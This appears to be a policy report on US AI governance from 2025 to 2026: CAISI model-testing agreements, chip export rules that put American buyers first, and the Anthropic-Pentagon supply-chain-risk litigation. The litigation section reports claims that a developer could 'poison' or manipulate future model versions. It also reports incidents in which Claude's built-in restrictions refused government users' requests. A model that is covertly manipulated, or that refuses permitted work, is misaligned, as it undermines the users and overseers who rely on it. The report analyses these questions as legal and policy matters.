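The 2024 Republican platform had promised to revoke Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Repeals Biden’s Executive Order on AI Development and Use*. The revocation immediately halted the order's safety and transparency requirements, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also stopped enforcing a Biden rule that would have put the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe.

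The testing agreements had a different fate. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, giving it access to their major new models before and after release. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, presented them as building on Biden's order and the 2023 promises. An incoming administration hostile to that order could easily have dropped them.

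The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute but gave it a new name and mission. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had too long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, but it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, defend American companies against what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

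Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relays the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties and industry. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competitiveness. Both were partly right. Testing continued, and by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

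On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Neither of NIST's announcements includes the text of a memorandum, but the agency's description of the testing changed considerably.

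| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Purpose | Research on capabilities and safety risks, and on ways to reduce the risks | Assessing national security capabilities and risks, improving products, and understanding international competition in AI |
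| Who takes part | The US institute, working with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies | CAISI, with evaluators from across the US government and the option of classified testing |
| Policy behind it | Biden's order and the 2023 promises | The commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan |

### Why the voluntary agreements lasted longer

The reporting duty ended partly because it rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke without Congress. Repealing a statute would have required an act of Congress, so the end of the reporting duty is only weak evidence about whether mandatory rules in general survive a change of president. The revocation also left the DPA's power to demand information in place, so a later president could restore the reports as long as Congress keeps renewing that part of the act.

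The companies had made the July 2023 promises themselves, so Trump had nothing to revoke. But he could have ended the testing agreements by closing the institute or ordering it to stop, so the legal explanation doesn't account for why he kept them.

Politics probably explains part of why the order and the memoranda fared differently. Trump had campaigned against Biden's order, while few voters had heard of the memoranda. The large developers had supported the order, but smaller technology entrepreneurs, many of them Trump backers, opposed it, according to The Star's *Trump scraps AI safety oversight* (2025). The order's reporting duty would have applied to almost none of these opponents, since it covered at most 15 companies with vast computing power. They may have objected to other parts of the long order, or feared that their own models would later cross the reporting threshold.

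The agreements were also more useful to the new administration than the reports would have been, because they let officials try the models for themselves, often without the safeguards that ordinary users meet. The administration could also adapt the agreements to its own priorities by talking to two companies, whereas to change a regulation it would normally have had to publish a proposal and invite comments. This gave it less reason to scrap them.

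Companies had their own reasons to stay in the agreements. They get expert feedback on their models and a single point of contact in the government, and they may hope that cooperation will make binding rules look unnecessary. The 2024 agreements came during a push for regulation that included a contested bill in California, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted. The May 2026 agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering some form of clearance for models before release. The negotiations must have taken longer than a day, but the companies may well have expected the White House to move in that direction. The threat of regulation can't be the only reason, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept their agreements after January 2025, when the federal threat had receded.

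The companies also gave up little by keeping the agreements. As NIST described them, the agreements did not require any company to turn away foreign customers or give American firms first access to a model. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted new terms from a new administration although no law required it, which suggests that developers will adjust to whoever is in office when they lose little by doing so. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a request that reduced their sales.

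### How much of the content survived

The most valuable part of the 2024 agreements, access to models before release, survived the change of president and spread from two companies to five. The testers kept working and had more models to test.

The aims narrowed, however. The 2023 promises had covered bias, discrimination and privacy as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and Biden's institute had a broad safety remit. Lutnick's list of risks for the centre is about national security, and the government lost interest in the social harms that the 2023 promises had covered. The narrower focus probably made the agreements easier for companies to defend to a Republican administration.

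The testing also became more national. In 2024 NIST said that the American institute would work closely with its British counterpart when giving the companies feedback. The May 2026 announcement mentions only American evaluators, which fits the White House's request four months later that OpenAI and Anthropic let American agencies test their models first. The announcement does not prove that the new memoranda exclude the British, who were still testing some American models that year under their own arrangements.

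Nothing replaced the early warning the reporting rule would have given. Under the proposed rule, every company above the threshold would have had to tell the government about large training runs up to six months ahead, as well as who held the weights and how it guarded them. NIST's announcements provide for evaluations and general information sharing, but not for a fixed schedule for disclosing future training runs. The agreements also cover only the companies that sign them. Meta, which had scored zero for weight security in the 2025 study, was not among the five that signed.

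## AI chips: rules that put American buyers first

A rule that gives some buyers priority binds every seller, unlike a testing agreement. In October 2025 the US Senate passed a rule giving American buyers priority for the chips used to train and run AI models. Congress dropped it from the final law, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department attached similar conditions to chip sales to China.

Nvidia designs most of these chips, and AMD is its main American rival. Frontier developers buy them or rent them from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A rule that puts American buyers first therefore reduces the chipmakers' sales and helps the developers. In most other cases, the government wants something from the developers.

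### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Banks called it "simply an American first amendment" to the annual defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The act would have changed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind US export controls on commercial technology, to require companies to get a licence before exporting advanced chips to a "country of concern".

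To get the licence, a company would have had to file a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers", as the law firm Baker Botts calls it in *“America First” for AI Chips*. The company would certify that it had given American buyers a right of first refusal (the chance to buy the chips before the foreign customer) and that it had no backlog of American requests. It also could not offer a better price abroad.

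Suppose a Chinese company ordered 10,000 chips. Nvidia would first have announced publicly that the chips were available, and American buyers would have had 15 days to decide, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. If an American company took 4,000, Nvidia could have applied for a licence to export the other 6,000, which the Commerce Department could still have refused.

The bill covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, but Executive Gov notes an exemption for chips "not designed or marketed for data centers". There were about two dozen countries of concern, including China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* reported in September 2025 that an earlier draft would have put American buyers ahead of customers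 in allied countries too.

### Why Congress dropped it

The act reached the Senate floor in a package of amendments to the 2026 defence bill. The Senate passed the bill by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025. The vote is weak evidence of how many senators wanted American buyers to get priority for chips, because the package was supposed to contain only uncontroversial amendments and the rest of the bill funded the military. The House version did not include the act.

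The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to remove it, and the administration worried that it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. Sacks also argued that China was quickly becoming less dependent on American chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against the act with White House support. By early December the act was no longer in the final bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

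The administration opposed a law requiring chipmakers to serve Americans first, though it later asked AI developers to do so. It believed that selling chips abroad served American interests better. A company can likewise resist a domestic-first rule while claiming to put the country first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same argument as the administration in April 2026, saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

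### Were American buyers going short?

Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. Supporters pointed to long waiting times. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked out about 12 months ahead in late 2024, according to Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales*. The group's president, Brad Carson, argued that while chips are scarce, each one sold abroad is one Americans cannot use.

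The two claims are compatible. A year's wait shows that chips were scarce, but not that Chinese customers caused the wait. Export controls already kept Blackwell chips out of China, so Americans weren't waiting behind Chinese buyers for them. Sales to China could still have delayed American orders indirectly, if the weaker chips Nvidia made for China used factory capacity or memory that could have gone into Blackwells. According to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, Nvidia was also developing a Blackwell-based chip for China, the B30A, which would have made the conflict more direct. But the supporters' figure doesn't show how many American orders a sale to China would delay.

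The large buyers were less hostile to the act than Nvidia was. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had backed it publicly and that officials at Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it. Under the act, both companies could expect to wait less for chips, and Chinese competitors would have found chips harder to get. Anthropic, which needs vast amounts of computing, had long argued for tighter controls on chips for China. These positions are poor evidence that these companies would accept a domestic-first rule for their own products, because a developer can, without contradiction, support such a rule for the chips it buys and oppose one for the models it sells.

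Policy analysts mostly criticised the act for its effect on the chipmakers. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared it to the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and objected that it would cover even older AI chips. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) argued that the act would make chipmakers less competitive globally. Foreign customers have reason to avoid a supplier whose other buyers can take over their orders. This objection was stronger against the early draft, which affected allies, than against the version the Senate passed, because buyers in China already faced American export controls.

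### The conditions for selling H200s to China

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation older than Blackwell, to approved customers in China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Before 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, presumed that it would refuse licence applications. It now decides case by case on the H200, AMD's MI325X and less advanced chips that were already on sale in the United States, if the exporter meets certain conditions.

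Three of the conditions put American buyers first. According to the text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must:

- certify that its exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times;
- certify that the exports will not divert factory capacity anywhere in the world from making similar or better chips for American users;
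- show that its total exports of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, for use there, since the chip's launch.

The first condition covers all of a company's advanced chips, so an American buyer waiting for a Blackwell can hold up the export of an H200.

Other conditions concern security. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, report how the customer will screen anyone who rents them remotely, and have an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment. If an exporter does not provide all the certifications, the agency goes back to presuming refusal. Providing them gets the exporter only a review, which can still end in refusal.

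| | GAIN AI Act, as passed by the Senate | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Statute | Regulation |
| Buyers affected | Those in about two dozen countries of concern | Those in China and Macau |
| What Americans get | Public notice and 15 days to buy first | The exporter's certification that it will not delay their orders |
| Limit tied to US sales | None | Half of US shipments of the same chip since launch |
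| Price | No better price abroad | No condition, but a separate 25% tariff |

The tariff also favours American buyers. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the rule requires chips for China to be tested in the United States before export, so they incur the tariff when they enter the country. Chips that stay in the United States to support the American technology supply chain are exempt, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

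### How the cap limits sales

The rule's introduction describes the cap as a share of units shipped. The binding text bases it on total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The two methods give the same result when all the chips are the same model.

A hypothetical chip has a score of 16,000. By January its maker has shipped 400,000 to American customers, with a combined score of 6.4 billion. The cap is half of that, 3.2 billion, which equals 200,000 chips. The maker exports all 200,000 to China by July. Meanwhile it ships another 100,000 to Americans, which raises the cap by 50,000 chips. It exports those 50,000 too, but by the following January American buyers have switched to a newer model.

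| | January | July | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped in the US since launch | 400,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Cap on exports to China | 200,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Already exported to China | 0 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Still allowed under the cap | 200,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

Sales of the newer model do not raise the cap, because the rule counts only chips with the same specifications. Chipmakers therefore have to stop exporting an older chip some time after Americans stop buying it. A chip designed only for China would have a cap of zero, so chipmakers could not use one to get around the rule. Chips that an American cloud company installs in its data centres abroad do not count either, because they are not used in the United States.

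The cap is weaker in the short term. Because it counts everything shipped since launch, the maker in the example could export 200,000 chips in January even if it shipped only 15,000 to Americans that month. The supply certification is meant to keep that month's American customers from having to wait. In July the cap leaves room for 50,000 more exports, but the maker may not export them if making them would delay an American order for the newer model.

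*BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre builder Introl, estimated that the policy would let China buy about 900,000 H200-class chips. If the cap sets that number, Americans had received about 1.8 million. The Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese buyers by November, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each buyer's licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips. Together, the ten could have bought up to a million chips, so on these rough figures the cap might eventually have limited sales.

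### China stopped the sales first

The Chinese government limited the trade before the cap could. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese companies had licences but almost no chips had arrived. Deliveries picked up in August, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But the Chinese government was restricting imports to make the country less dependent on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

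On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, amid scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive whose former company is under investigation by prosecutors over chip smuggling. Nvidia's new chair said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing's restrictions, the politics in Washington or both could explain the decision. There is no basis for crediting the priority conditions, since nothing suggests that American buyers had run short of H200s.

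### Later changes and the successor bill

In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule that requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to the investment writer Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. The exemption depends on where a company is based, whereas the January cap defines American demand by where the chips are used. An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia therefore benefits from the exemption but does not count as American demand under the cap.

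The November rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Gayed's list of repeals does not include the H200 conditions. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the government was still considering H200 sales case by case in early December.

Senator Jim Banks reintroduced the GAIN AI Act as a separate bill in November 2025, but it had not become law by late June 2026. He later focused more on the AI OVERWATCH Act. His *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) presents it as building on the January rule, which had already incorporated the "core principles" of the GAIN AI Act. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, before approving exports of less advanced AI chips to countries of concern, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity. The act would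 ban exports of the more advanced Blackwell chips to those countries for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. It would not restore American buyers' right of first refusal.

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften these provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Nvidia had won the same fight in 2025, but its position was weaker this time. In early December senators questioned Huang, by then back as chief executive, at a hearing about chips diverted to China, and support for tighter controls grew in both parties. By 9 December the House's final version of the 2027 defence bill included OVERWATCH and two other export-control bills, and Congress was expected to pass it within days.

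### What a written rule adds, and how sellers can get round it

A written rule binds competitors equally. When the White House asked 3M to stop exporting masks in 2020, the company might have worried that rivals would take the customers it dropped. Nvidia and AMD face the same H200 conditions, so neither loses business to the other by obeying them. A company can also show foreign customers the rule to explain that it has no choice, which is harder after an informal request.

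Officials can also check compliance with a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely verify the certifications, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters of the legal risk they take in signing them. But the January rule gives American buyers no notice of a planned export, so they may never learn that they had grounds to complain. The GAIN AI Act would have given them that notice. Neither measure would force a chipmaker to accept an American order, whereas a rated order under the Defense Production Act can.

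The cap is fairly easy to verify from shipping records, but the supply conditions are much harder to check. The rule allows for normal lead times, so if American customers normally wait a year, a company can argue that a year-long wait is no delay. To prove that exports diverted factory capacity, officials would have to estimate what the factory would otherwise have made, and the chipmaker knows far more about that than they do. The right of first refusal had a different weakness, because American companies could have used it to keep chips from Chinese rivals even when they did not urgently need the chips themselves.

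Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Neither these chips nor smuggled ones count towards the cap. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported that the November rule restricts remote access to chips. According to Gayed, however, the restriction applies only above a combined performance score of 12 million, equivalent to about 750 of the chips in the example.

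The government can loosen its own rule more easily than companies can evade it. Export law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security change the H200 conditions without first inviting public comment, and officials decide each licence application. The January rule relaxed a near-ban. It gave American buyers priority but let China buy chips that the government had previously presumed it would refuse to license. If OVERWATCH becomes law, a future administration will not be able to remove the duty to certify that American supply is sufficient without Congress. But the Commerce Department will still decide whether supply is sufficient, and an administration that wants the exports to go ahead will have a strong incentive to find that it is.

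## The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use of Claude

Nvidia resisted rules about who could buy its products, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, was about how an existing customer could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the American military and gave up most of its conditions to do so. It kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

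The Pentagon then went much further than ending a contract by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A court in California has struck down one label, but a court in Washington has upheld the other, which Anthropic was still fighting in November 2026.

### What Anthropic had already agreed to

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on undisputed facts, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

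Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the military than for the public. By January 2026, the military version allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

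In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two restrictions, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended in a long email exchange with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

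Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Better models could remove the first objection, but the second would last until Congress changed the law.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, restrictions on these uses would have had little practical effect on the military, and the two sides were mostly arguing about who should set the limits.

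A promise to stay within the law gives less protection against autonomous weapons than against surveillance. Policy on those weapons comes from a Pentagon directive, which the secretary can change. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, a much weaker check than requiring their approval.

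Anthropic also offered some flexibility, which worsened the dispute. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Michael took this as a claim to an "approval role" in military operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

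### The ultimatum

Both sides argued their case publicly as well as by email. Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead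 use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions, although it is uncertain whether the act allows this.

He never invoked the act, but his threat to do so later helped Anthropic in court. Judge Lin found the threat inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

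At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud computing to the military. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), they are the only publicly held companies that own 10% or more of its stock.

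### What OpenAI accepted

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth's January directive covered all Pentagon AI contracts, so OpenAI presumably accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. The agreement also seems to have included some safeguards. In a staff memo leaked to the news site The Information, Amodei described a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on, and he dismissed it as "safety theater". This is the opinion of a rival who had just lost the business to OpenAI.

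Some employees of competing companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers' willingness to supply the Pentagon still weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had alternatives. It also weakened the government's later argument for drastic measures, since a customer with several suppliers can switch instead.

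### Two laws and two courts

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, dated 3 March, that designated it a supply-chain risk. One did so under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the other under 41 U.S.C. 4713, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published on Wiley Connect by a law firm that advises contractors.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
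|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence authorisation act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| The feared conduct | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | A similar list, which also includes to "manipulate" a product |
| Main safeguards | A written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the company and a chance to respond, which the Pentagon can postpone in urgent cases |
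| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Congress passed the older law because it worried that a globalised computer industry left the military open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

The 2018 law requires companies to file challenges directly with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The older law has no such provision, so Anthropic challenged that designation in a district court in San Francisco, where it could also challenge the president's instruction to agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. It filed both cases on 9 March. Because the Pentagon had used both laws,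 Anthropic had to win both cases to stop being designated a supply chain risk.

### The first rulings, in March and April

Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March blocking the president's instruction, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She wrote that the measures appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation". Her order neither required the Pentagon to buy Claude nor stopped it from lawfully switching to another supplier.

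The case also forced the government to narrow its position from a ban on "any commercial activity". Its lawyers acknowledged that the designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude for commercial work or for work for other agencies. A contractor could also use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor.

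On 8 April a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but thought the government had more at stake. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during an active conflict. The panel found little precedent and did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

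Retired military officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein all filed briefs supporting Anthropic. When Anthropic filed its main brief in April, no outside party had yet filed one in that court supporting the government. But two of the three judges seemed unpersuaded when they heard the case on 19 May. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

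### The August judgment of unlawful retaliation

Judge Lin issued her final judgment on 27 August, six months after the president's post. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

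The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed, citing *NRA v. Vullo*, because Anthropic had been debating the proper limits on military AI as well as bargaining over a contract. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others.

She relied mainly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government's whole rationale for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had risen partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

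The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. But the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without raising this concern. Government lawyers also said in another filing that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the terms, so its refusal did not explain them. This argument is weaker than the evidence from the memo, because the refusal could have made officials stop trusting the company.

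On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon would have had little reason to sign a new contract with Anthropic if it had truly feared sabotage by the company.

The designation also failed under the statute. Judge Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert attacks by adversaries, not open disagreements about contract terms. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not contest Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Judge Lin answered that many software suppliers could try this, and that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides when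 to install it.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. In six identical letters to congressional committees, Hegseth did not discuss the milder measures he was supposed to have considered.

Anthropic won nearly all its claims. Judge Lin struck down the designation, blocked the government-wide ban, and blocked Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government's lawyers admitted had no basis in statute. The company lost its separate claim, based on the *Youngstown* steel seizure case, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

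### The September ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in the continued use of Claude, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a news site that covers AI disputes.

The decision depended heavily on the word "manipulate". The majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails when needed. It did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it cannot switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

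The majority also cited past incidents. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the record linked the inquiry to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the inquiry had raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software.

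Judge Lin had inferred much less from similar evidence. The refusals that the government stressed in her court came from the ordinary commercial model, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei had also told it that the company had no objection to how the military used Claude in the operation.

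The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Anthropic had also complained that it got no warning, but the majority considered any error harmless because the Pentagon had sent its evidence on 19 March, heard Anthropic's response and confirmed the designation on 3 June.

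Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read that word as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress had not meant it to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

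That warning should concern OpenAI. If training limits into a model counts as "manipulating" it, the majority's reading could apply to almost any frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to find that a particular developer's limits created a risk, but the ruling makes such a finding easier to defend.

### Can both courts be right?

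Judge Lin's and the D.C. Circuit's readings of the statutes can both be correct. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. That section concerns adversaries, while the statute before the D.C. Circuit covers any person, so conduct that falls outside section 3252 could still fall under the broader statute.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the First Amendment is the same in both courts. They differ partly because the courts emphasised different speech. In rejecting the claim, the D.C. Circuit referred to Anthropic's support for regulation, which the company had expressed for years without losing its clearance. Judge Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, which came days before the punishment and was cited in Michael's memo as a reason for it. Her explanation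 fits the timing and the documents better. The majority's explanation is still somewhat persuasive, because the Pentagon had been demanding the lawful-use clause since the autumn and Anthropic was still refusing it at the deadline.

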